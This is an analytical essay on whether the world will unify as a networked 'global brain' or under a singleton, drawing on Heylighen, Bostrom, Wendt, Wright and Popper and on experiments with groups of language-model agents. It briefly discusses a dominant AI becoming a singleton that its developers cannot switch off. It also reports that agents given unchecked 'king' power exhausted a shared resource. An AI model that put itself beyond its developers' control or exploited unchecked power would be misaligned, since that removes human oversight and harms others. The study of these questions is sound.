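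Researchers already collect much of the necessary data. The Open Observatory of Network Interference tests which sites people can open in different countries, and Internet Outage Detection and Analysis records when networks go down. FREE Network combined both with Access Now's list of shutdowns to study Russia, but nobody seems to have produced a figure for the whole world. A global figure would have to cover forbidden subjects as well as harmless ones, and count a message as exchanged only if the recipient could understand it, perhaps through machine translation. If the figure fell for several years in a row, the planet would be becoming less integrated, even if the number of users and the traffic between countries were still growing.

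## A network or a single controller: two end states compared

A global brain requires open communication between people and a singleton requires power over them, so either could exist without the other. A world dictatorship could keep its subjects from talking to one another, and two hundred independent states could share everything they know. The forecasts conflict mainly because Heylighen argues that no single machine can have an intelligence far above the human level, while Bostrom considers such a machine one of the leading candidates for a singleton.

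### Heylighen's case against a central intelligence

Heylighen accepts that technology may soon produce an explosion of intelligence. In the abstract of his paper "Return to Eden?", reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he expects this intelligence to be spread across people and machines connected by the internet. He compares its future powers to omniscience and omnipotence. He calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" but sees many dangers on the way.

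One argument for a network is that knowledge is dispersed. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. A bus driver knows which stop floods after heavy rain, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a different brand of soap. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time it reaches a central office, and people never think to report the rest.

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, limits what a controller can do even with perfect information. Suppose a pump can break in twelve ways, each of which needs its own repair. A mechanic who knows only three repairs can't always get it working. If any one repair has a different result for each fault, then

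number of different results ≥ number of faults / number of repairs

With three repairs, the mechanic will get at least four different results, whichever three she chooses. She needs all twelve to get the same result every time.

The law seems to favour local control. Suppose each of 200 regions may have any one of ten crop diseases. A central office that gave every region its orders would need a different set of orders for each of the 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations, while 200 local offices would need only ten responses each. Heylighen wrote in 2007 that models with a "Big Brother"-like planning module had proved unrealistic for most living and social systems.

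But the central office could send every region the same list of ten diseases and their treatments, and stay in charge while the regions chose treatments from it. A controller also needs variety only for the things it wants to control. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. It would have to recognize many ways of building a dangerous weapon but wouldn't have to manage farming.

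Heylighen's other argument is that intelligence requires constant, detailed interaction with the world through a body's senses and movement, so it can't develop in a closed system. A machine that designs a plough by thought alone, for example, won't discover that the local soil is full of stones. He made this argument in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed how AI might improve itself until it far surpassed people.

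Heylighen gives good reasons to think that a planetary intelligence would need many ways to observe and act on the world, but his argument rules out only a machine cut off from it. An AI system with cameras, robots and millions of users could learn about the stones and still belong to one agency. Dispersed knowledge is also less of an obstacle for AI than for a government ministry. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model. A coordinating agent could deal with all of them without layers of managers.

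### A danger that everyone can see

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems, such as arms races and the overuse of shared resources, which people may understand well and still be unable to solve.

Climate change is a good test, because scientists around the world have worked together to detect it. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide continuously in 1958, and a UN panel has published regular assessments since 1990. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since 1990.

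Suppose each of 100 equal countries can cut its emissions at a cost of $10 billion, and each cut prevents $50 billion of damage that would be spread equally across all of them. If every country makes the cut, each gains 100 × $0.5 billion − $10 billion = $40 billion. But a country's own cut saves it only $0.5 billion, so whatever the others do, it is $9.5 billion better off not cutting.

If scientists discover that the damage is twice as bad, a country's own cut saves it $1 billion, which is still far less than $10 billion. The network now has important new information, but no country has a selfish reason to act on it.

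In the original example, a country would cut emissions out of self-interest only if it suffered more than a fifth of the world's damage. A singleton would suffer all of it. But if the 100 countries merged into four equal blocs, each bloc would suffer a quarter, and every $10 billion it spent on cuts would save it $12.5 billion. So reducing the number of decision-makers can solve this problem well before only one is left.

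Countries can also enforce an agreement among themselves. If countries that cut emissions taxed imports from those that didn't, and the tax cost each outsider $12 billion, joining would be cheaper than staying out. The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and every UN member has since joined. The 2015 Paris climate agreement lets countries set their own targets and has no comparable penalty. Trade penalties work only if members are willing to pay more for imports, and a powerful outsider may retaliate.

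### Can a network be a singleton?

Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for enforcement without a ruler. One of his examples is a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Suppose that following the code costs a merchant 1 a year, and that favours from other followers would be worth 4 if everyone followed it. If a share *x* of merchants follow it, each follower gains 4*x* − 1 and everyone else gains 0. Joining is profitable when more than a quarter of merchants have joined, and the code could then spread to everyone, provided merchants can tell who follows it. To count as a singleton, the code would also have to direct people towards common goals, so a simple rule against theft would not be enough.

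Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures as one agency if they converged on the same basic values, even though nobody would be giving orders. A singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

A global brain could therefore be a singleton if it had the two powers in Bostrom's definition. Four cases show how demanding they are:

| | Could it prevent threats to itself? | Could it control taxes, territory and other major features of the world? |
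|---|---|---|
| **Present internet** | No, because governments can cut or filter it | No |
| **World market** | No, because states can block trade and seize property | It influences them but doesn't decide them |
| **Federation of states** | Only if it includes every state and can stop members from leaving | Yes, if it can tax its members and settle their borders |
| **Dominant AI** | Only if nobody can switch it off or build a rival | Yes, if it can enforce its decisions |

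The market can strongly influence governments. In 2022 the British government abandoned most of its planned tax cuts after investors sold its bonds. But no agency had decided what British taxes should be, and the market relies on states to enforce contracts.

A world federation would qualify as a single controller if it could hold its members by force, as the United States did in the 1860s, but not if they could leave, as Britain left the European Union. An AI system far more capable than any rival would not qualify if its developers could switch it off, because they would have authority over it. A government that could arrest the developers would have higher authority still.

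A global brain with both powers would be very different from the one Heylighen describes. He compares the police, courts and army to an immune system that protects society from invaders and criminals. Each state now has its own, and armies exist largely to fight one another. To protect a whole planet, they would need a common commander or a code they all obeyed, and people would have less freedom to defy the network. Heylighen may not be forecasting anything so unified. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he leaves open whether the result will be one human "super-being" or many enhanced individuals, which he calls "meta-beings".

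Bostrom's broad definition makes his forecast more likely to come true but less informative. Either a world dictatorship or a world whose people all came to share the same values would confirm it, so the forecast leaves open whether the planet will have a controller.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can't compare the same planet with and without a central authority, but they can make that comparison with small groups of AI agents, most of them language models that use tools and send one another messages. These experiments test Heylighen's claims about dispersed knowledge when the agents share a goal, and are closer to Bostrom's coordination problems when the agents' interests conflict.

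Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams that had a central coordinator with teams of equals, giving each the same tools and computing budget. The figures show how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent:

| Task | Central coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
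| Planning in a crafting game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The team of equals had its clearest advantage in web research, probably because that task benefits from searching in many directions at once. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work only hindered progress.

Self-organizing teams of up to five language model agents did badly on programming tasks in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Teams whose tasks were assigned in advance typically finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while teams that divided the work themselves worked at only 0.88 times its speed. Their members overwrote one another's files, and their code failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the other teams. But the self-organizing teams lost less time to slow members, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work.

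Communication is part of the difficulty, because a group of *n* agents who all talk to each other needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Five agents need 10 links. A thousand need 499,500, or only 999 if one of them coordinates the rest. But a coordinator's mistakes affect everyone. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of robots that all stood idle because their central planner had wrongly estimated how much of the job was done.

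*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence that mixing centralized and decentralized control works better than either extreme. It tested fifteen arrangements, from fully centralized to fully decentralized. In five of six comparisons, at least one of the thirteen mixed arrangements beat both extremes. But if all fifteen were equally good and only luck separated them, a mixed arrangement would still be expected to come first in about five of six comparisons, because thirteen of the fifteen are mixed.

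### When the agents' interests conflict

Other experiments gave AI agents a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight or twenty agents harvested from the resource for up to six rounds. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed leader, and some elected one each round. Leaders proposed a policy and reported on the harvest but couldn't punish anyone. Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders.

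Much depended on the leader's character. In one set of runs with eight agents, the stock lasted an average of 1.9 rounds without a leader and 4.5 with elected leaders. It lasted 5.8 rounds under a fixed leader instructed to value the group's welfare, but only 1.1 under one given competitive instructions. Bostrom likewise warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

These results probably exaggerate what leaders can do without enforcement. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so they may follow a leader's policy more readily than governments would. The groups with elections also included several candidates instructed to be generous, whose own small harvests helped preserve the stock.

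Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested a different kind of power. Four agents shared a pool worth $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original $120. Together they could take $60 a round indefinitely. With four equal agents, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool for all twelve rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king", who chose last and could take everything that remained. With a king, four of those five models exhausted the pool in at least some runs, and three did so in every run.

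Borah's kings could take from the pool but couldn't limit what others took, so the experiment doesn't show that enforcement fails. It does show the danger of giving one agent power that nobody can check, which is also the main difficulty with Stewart's managers.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closest to a network that enforces its own rules. Five agents could propose rules and vote on them, and the program automatically carried out the winning ones. This raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when the resource could support all five agents, but the advantage disappeared when it could not. Automatic enforcement is also an unusual benefit, since countries that vote for a climate treaty still have to find someone to enforce it.

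### General intelligence as a network

Tomašev and colleagues propose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower systems. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Several specialists may cost less than one very capable model used for everything.

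Evans and colleagues see something similar inside individual models. They report that models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, simulate debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate. This supports Heylighen's view that intelligence is social, but it doesn't rule out a singleton, since a system can contain disagreement and still act as one power, as a government does when its ministries disagree.

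Connecting many agents isn't enough to make them intelligent as a group. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents together did no better on hard reasoning problems than the best individual models. Most posts received no reply. Heylighen could answer that links grow stronger only when agents benefit from using them, and these agents may have had little to gain from replying.

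A patchwork might need an orchestrator, a system that decides which agent gets each task. Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator could turn a loose network into a general intelligence quite suddenly, though they also think a general intelligence could emerge without one. If most agents came to depend on one company's orchestrator, that company could decide which of them received work, which would make it the controller of a network that began without one.

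## Where the theories rely on purpose

Some forecasts of planetary unity seem to assume that evolution or history has a purpose, as a company does when it builds an orchestrator for AI agents. Critics call this teleology, which means explaining a process by the end it leads to. The term covers four different ideas, some of which scientists use every day, but many social scientists treat the word alone as a refutation.

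### Acorns, watches, thermostats and marbles

The oldest idea of purpose is that an end draws a process towards itself, as if the future oak pulled the acorn upwards. Michael Ruse's *Darwin and Design* finds a version of it in Aristotle, who tended to see a vital force within the world that directs things towards perfection. To support the idea, a biologist would have to find acorns that became oaks when ordinary causes should have produced something else. Nobody has found any, and biologists have dropped the idea.

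A designer's purpose comes from outside the thing designed and exists before it. A watch has a spring because a watchmaker wanted it to tell the time. This explanation works for watches because we know watchmakers exist. Anyone who applies this kind of explanation to the living world needs independent evidence of a designer, or at least features that would be much less likely without one.

A thermostat pursues a goal through feedback, turning the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it gets warmer. Biologists explain body temperature in a similar way. They can test such an explanation by disturbing the system, seeing whether it corrects itself, and looking for the part that detects the error. Feedback explains how a system keeps to a goal but not where the goal came from. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) distinguishes goal-directedness from self-directedness, and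 associates the self-control of living things with their ability to take the initiative and change themselves.

A system can also settle into the same stable state from many starting points without a goal. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Scientists accept this kind of explanation too, but it needs either many trials from different starting points or enough knowledge of the forces to show that every path leads to the same place. If the bowl has two hollows, where the marble stops depends on where it started.

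### Wendt's world state

The most ambitious defence of teleology in this field comes from Alexander Wendt, whom *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) called perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations. His *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) predicted a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, but none could decide on its own to go to war. He would count a completed European Union as a world state if it covered the planet. He guessed that this would happen within "100–200(?) years", though he said his argument didn't depend on the date. Taagepera and Nemčok's trends pointed to about the year 4600.

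The theory starts from anarchy, which in the study of international relations means the absence of any authority above states. With nobody to protect it, a state arms itself, and its neighbours arm in response. Better weapons can win wars, so states develop more destructive ones. Wendt borrows a comparison from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who likens states in the nuclear age to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break. States that can no longer protect their people have a reason to organize security on a larger scale.

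Wendt thinks fear is not enough, however. Nuclear powers can deter each other for decades, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. And even if all states would be safer under a common authority, they may not trust one another enough to create one.

Wendt finds the missing motive in what the philosopher Hegel called the struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as persons with rights, and some will die for it. In Hegel's example of a master and a slave, the slave resents the master, and the master gains little from the respect of someone whose opinion he considers worthless. In the long run, only equals can give each other recognition that satisfies both. Wendt argues that national borders keep recognition unequal, because a state at war may kill people just for belonging to another country.

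He expects the fear of war and the desire for recognition to carry the world through five stages:

1. **A system of states.** No state accepts another's right to exist. The strong conquer the weak, who later try to break away, while equals wear each other out.
2. **A society of states.** States respect one another's independence but still fight limited wars. As these wars become more destructive, people grow less willing to die in them.
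3. **A world society.** States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim if one of them turns violent.
4. **Collective security.** Every state defends every other, but any of them can still leave and rearm.
5. **A world state.** States give up the right to use force on their own authority.

The step from a world society to collective security shows how the mechanism is supposed to work. Suppose countries A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be peaceful. A therefore has a selfish reason to defend B, and B has the same reason to defend A. Wendt thinks they will eventually come to care about each other's safety for its own sake.

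The world may skip a stage or slip back to an earlier one, but Wendt claims that "any step backwards will eventually be balanced by two steps forward".

The great powers are the greatest obstacle because they have the most to lose. Wendt expects smaller countries and armed groups to acquire more dangerous weapons, and smaller countries to form federations. He thinks this will continue until the great powers find it safer to accept a common authority. He concludes that it is clear what rational great powers "should" do, but that is not a forecast of what they will do. Nuclear weapons have existed for more than 80 years, and no great power has given up control of its own.

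### Can an end explain a process?

Wendt knew that his argument would look unscientific, so he defended the method before using it. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause, which for a house are the builders' labour, the bricks, the blueprint and the purpose of the people who build it. Modern science concentrates on causes like the builders' labour, but Wendt thinks a complete explanation needs all four. His main example of an unconscious end is a growing embryo. A puppy doesn't try to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or death prevents it. A biologist who didn't know what an adult dog was like could not fully explain the puppy's growth.

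Wendt argues that conditions that exist now, such as a puppy's DNA or the anarchy between states, limit what the parts of a system can do, and he denies that the future acts on the present. Unstable arrangements give way to others until the system reaches one that lasts, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. There is nothing unscientific about this, but it means that present conditions explain the outcome and the world state itself does not. If anarchy and the desire for recognition work as Wendt says, they will produce a world state, and calling it their end makes that outcome no more likely.

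The theory needs evidence of convergence. Wendt admits that nobody has seen an international system reach its final state, the same difficulty as with Wright's poppy seed. He proposes looking instead at the history of the system, the histories of individual states, and computer simulations. He cites Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 now. But this decline doesn't show that the number will keep falling rather than stay at about 200.

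Wendt also treats the break-up of the colonial empires as evidence for his theory. Colonized peoples won recognition by becoming independent, and he thinks they need it before they can join a larger union willingly. This is a reasonable account of decolonization, but if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, counting states can't test it. A better test would be whether countries that treat one another as equals then place their armies under a common command that none of them can leave, which even the members of the European Union have not done.

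Thinkers who reason from the end of history have also disagreed about what the end is, and there may be more than one stable outcome. Kant expected a peaceful federation of republics, and Hegel expected separate nation-states that would still fight wars. P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, a direct reply to Wendt, argues that the stable outcome is a network of governance, not a state.

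A puppy can die before it becomes a dog, and a system of states could be destroyed before it becomes a world state. Wendt says death is not an end state, because a dead system is no longer a system. This definition is fair, but it does not help a forecaster. The weapons that Wendt expects to drive states together could destroy them first, and that disaster would come from the arms race at the centre of his theory rather than from an outside accident. A world state is inevitable only if no other permanent outcome, such as extinction, can come first.

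Even if a world state formed, it would have no foreigners to define itself against, and in Wendt's theory a stable identity depends on recognition by someone else. Wendt answers that the state and its citizens could recognize each other, and that the state could contrast itself with the violent past, as modern Germany does with the Nazi state. This might preserve a sense of identity, but memories fade, and there would be no rival state to compete with a government that performs badly.

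### Shannon's objection

Vaughn Shannon, another political scientist, accused Wendt of abandoning his own approach by treating a world state as certain. Wendt was one of the founders of constructivism, the view that the identities and interests of states arise largely from how they treat one another and can therefore change. He had summed it up in the phrase "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon argued in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that, if so, history can move backwards as well as forwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable.

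Wendt had tried to leave room for choice. In his theory, people decide which route to take and how fast, and they remain responsible for how much suffering there is along the way. In his reply, published with the objection as Shannon and Wendt (2005), he named three benefits of teleological thinking. It makes people aware that their daily actions help or hinder the final outcome, gives them hope of a world state, and encourages the belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

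Awareness and hope may motivate people, but they are not evidence that a world state is coming. And if humanity can decide its own fate, it can presumably reject a world state.

Shannon's objection still allows some free choices to be predicted. If a theatre catches fire, we can predict that nearly everyone in it will freely choose to leave, because they all have the same strong reason. Wendt would need to show that the reasons for a world state are as strong for nearly every government, including the most powerful ones. People also have reasons to refuse, such as fear of a tyranny nobody could escape.

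### Wright's argument for purpose

In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) suggests that evolution may have a purpose. He begins with William Paley, the English clergyman who argued in 1802 that living things, like watches, must have had a designer. Richard Dawkins replied in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that natural selection can produce the appearance of design without a designer. Wright accepts this reply but thinks Dawkins "unwittingly laid the foundation" for a different argument. If a mindless process can build organisms that pursue goals, then a purpose can work through ordinary physical causes.

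In an article for Beliefnet, a website about religion, Wright imagines Paley watching a film of a developing egg cell. The cell divides, and its descendants specialize as muscle or brain and form a large, integrated body. Paley would take this direction as evidence of design, and Wright thinks he would be partly right, because natural selection shaped the process. Wright says the history of life looks similar. Cells multiplied, specialized and joined into larger wholes, and people are now forming something like a planetary brain. He argues that if direction is evidence of design in an embryo, it should be some evidence of design in evolution too.

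The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed this with Wright in a filmed interview and later answered him in Beliefnet. Dennett accepts that movement towards functionality "by design" would be evidence of purpose, though only of the limited kind that an embryo has. But he denies that the history of life shows such movement. In his view, an embryo's growth shows signs of selection among its ancestors, whereas life on Earth as a whole has grown only "because it can happen".

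To answer Dennett, Wright would need evidence of something like a population of planets that reproduced, passed on their characteristics and competed. Selection could then have favoured planets whose life developed towards a global brain. Evidence of a designer would also work, but nobody has found either kind of evidence.

Wright's two main claims also pull against each other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that evolution has a purpose, and that a purpose would make its direction certain. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, the chance of purpose after seeing the direction is

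0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

where *q* is the chance of the same direction without a purpose. If *q* is only 1 per cent, the chance of purpose rises to 92 per cent. But Wright argues that non-zero-sum games make the growth of complexity very likely anyway. If *q* is 90 per cent, the chance of purpose rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. So the better his mechanism explains the direction of evolution, the less that direction tells us about purpose.

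He could reply that the purpose lies in the laws of nature that make the mechanism work. But then direction would no longer be the evidence. He would need to show that such laws are unlikely without a designer, and we have no other universes to compare with ours.

Wright's summary in Metanexus says only that the direction "suggests that maybe" there is a larger purpose, although Scientific American's *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?* read his 2016 essay as answering "yes". The biologist Jerry Coyne found the argument too vague to test. *Robert Wright* (2009), on Why Evolution Is True, calls the structure of an earlier version unfalsifiable, and *Robert Wright in the NYT* (2016), on the same site, objects that Wright never says what the purposive force is.

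In *The God Test*, Wright connects the question of purpose to the idea that people live in a computer simulation. He doesn't know whether they do, but he thinks the idea appeals partly because technological history seems to have a storyline and to be approaching a climax. Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* describes the claim about purpose as possibly the most contentious in the book. A sense of climax is weak evidence of purpose, since people in many earlier periods also believed history was reaching its decisive moment.

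### Taking the purpose away

Teilhard's theory depends the most on purpose. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* he defines orthogenesis as "a prescribed orientation offsetting the effect of chance", and he says a "powerful field of attraction" overcomes the tendency of lineages to diverge. Medawar objected to this use of physical terms. Without the attraction, Teilhard still has his observations that culture passes between peoples, machines form one connected system, and people on a crowded globe affect one another more. These make closer contact likely but give no reason to expect a final union or Omega.

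Wright's forecast hardly changes without the assumption of purpose, because it is based entirely on trade, technology and common dangers. He writes that humanity faces an epic challenge "whether or not we live in a universe imbued with purpose". In a universe without purpose, people may still need unity, but it would not be the goal of history.

Heylighen's theory doesn't rely on a cosmic purpose. Ants, shoppers and firms pursue their own goals, and the links between them strengthen when they help. This can explain how order spreads without a plan. It doesn't show that the order must be a single network, since several separate networks could also be stable, especially if governments keep them apart.

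Stewart also relies on selection for every step so far. In *Evolution's Arrow*, he considers Gould's objection that selection only adapts organisms to local conditions. Snow hares may evolve thicker fur as winters get colder, but the trend stops when the winters stop changing. Stewart replies that cooperation is useful in any conditions, so selection can keep favouring it. But people must choose the final step. Human purpose is not mysterious, but without it his theory explains how competing states arose and not why they would unite.

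Bostrom's arguments don't rely on purpose either. His argument about a decisive lead in AI describes a possible cause of unification and doesn't depend on the historical trend, as the earlier removal test showed. His forecast of gradual unification mostly extends that trend, which is a separate problem from relying on purpose.

### A trend is not a law

The philosopher Karl Popper explained the problem in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law of nature states what always happens under certain conditions. For example, pure water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at normal sea-level pressure. A trend is only a record of what has happened in one place and period. Popper's example was population growth, which might continue for centuries and then change within a decade. The growth rate of world population stopped rising in the 1960s.

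Popper added that history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods. A forecaster in 1900 could not have allowed for nuclear weapons or the internet. Popper dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Wendt acknowledges the same danger, that people who think they know where history is going may feel entitled to force others along.

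Popper accepted that if we know what causes a trend, we can project it for as long as the causes last. Suppose the water in a bath is rising by 2 centimetres a minute. Someone who knows only this will expect it to be 40 centimetres deep after 20 minutes, but someone who also knows about the tap, the plug and the overflow hole at 35 centimetres will expect it to stop there. Knowing the mechanism makes the forecast more reliable and shows where it will fail.

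Stewart accepts this requirement. He compares a trend without a known cause to the shapes people see in the stars, and points out that many writers had proposed evolution before Darwin, who persuaded scientists by explaining how it worked. Wendt makes a similar point against liberal forecasts of peace, which he says hold only if institutions, trade and democracy continue. His own theory also depends on conditions, such as the survival of states and the continued spread of dangerous weapons, although he believes it does not.

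The growth of states also depends on conditions such as war between neighbours, one of its best-supported causes. Conquest has declined since 1945, so the 5,000-year trend is now a less reliable guide to the future.

### History told from its latest stage

A trend can look more purposeful than it was to someone who knows how it turned out. Teilhard wrote that before humans, Nature "had failed for lack of suitable material" to unite individuals beyond the family. On this account, termites are a failed attempt at humanity, although they have flourished for more than 100 million years. In 1931, the historian Herbert Butterfield criticized "Whig" historians for the same habit of treating the past as a march towards the present.

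The territorial state is a good example. Wendt traces the mutual recognition of European states to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. In a thesis that uses Wendt's article as a foil, Fischer argues that little at the time suggested such states would become dominant. They developed over centuries before and after the treaties, alongside other kinds of political community, and the people involved had no reason to think the outcome was inevitable.

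The choice of a final date matters just as much. In 1925, with the British Empire at its largest, a historian could have described the previous five centuries as the gradual unification of the world under European rule. By 1995, a historian could have described the same centuries as a long struggle that ended in independence for nearly 200 countries. Both could have used accurate facts and left out those that didn't fit the outcome.

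E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues that path dependence undermines theories in which history moves towards a fixed end, including Wendt's. A process is path-dependent if early events, even accidental ones, affect where it ends up. Mathematicians illustrate this with an urn containing one red ball and one white one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After 1,000 draws, each new ball changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mixture has almost settled. But it could have settled anywhere, because every possible number of red balls was equally likely at the start. Someone who watched only one urn settle at 72 per cent red might well conclude, wrongly, that it had been heading there all along.
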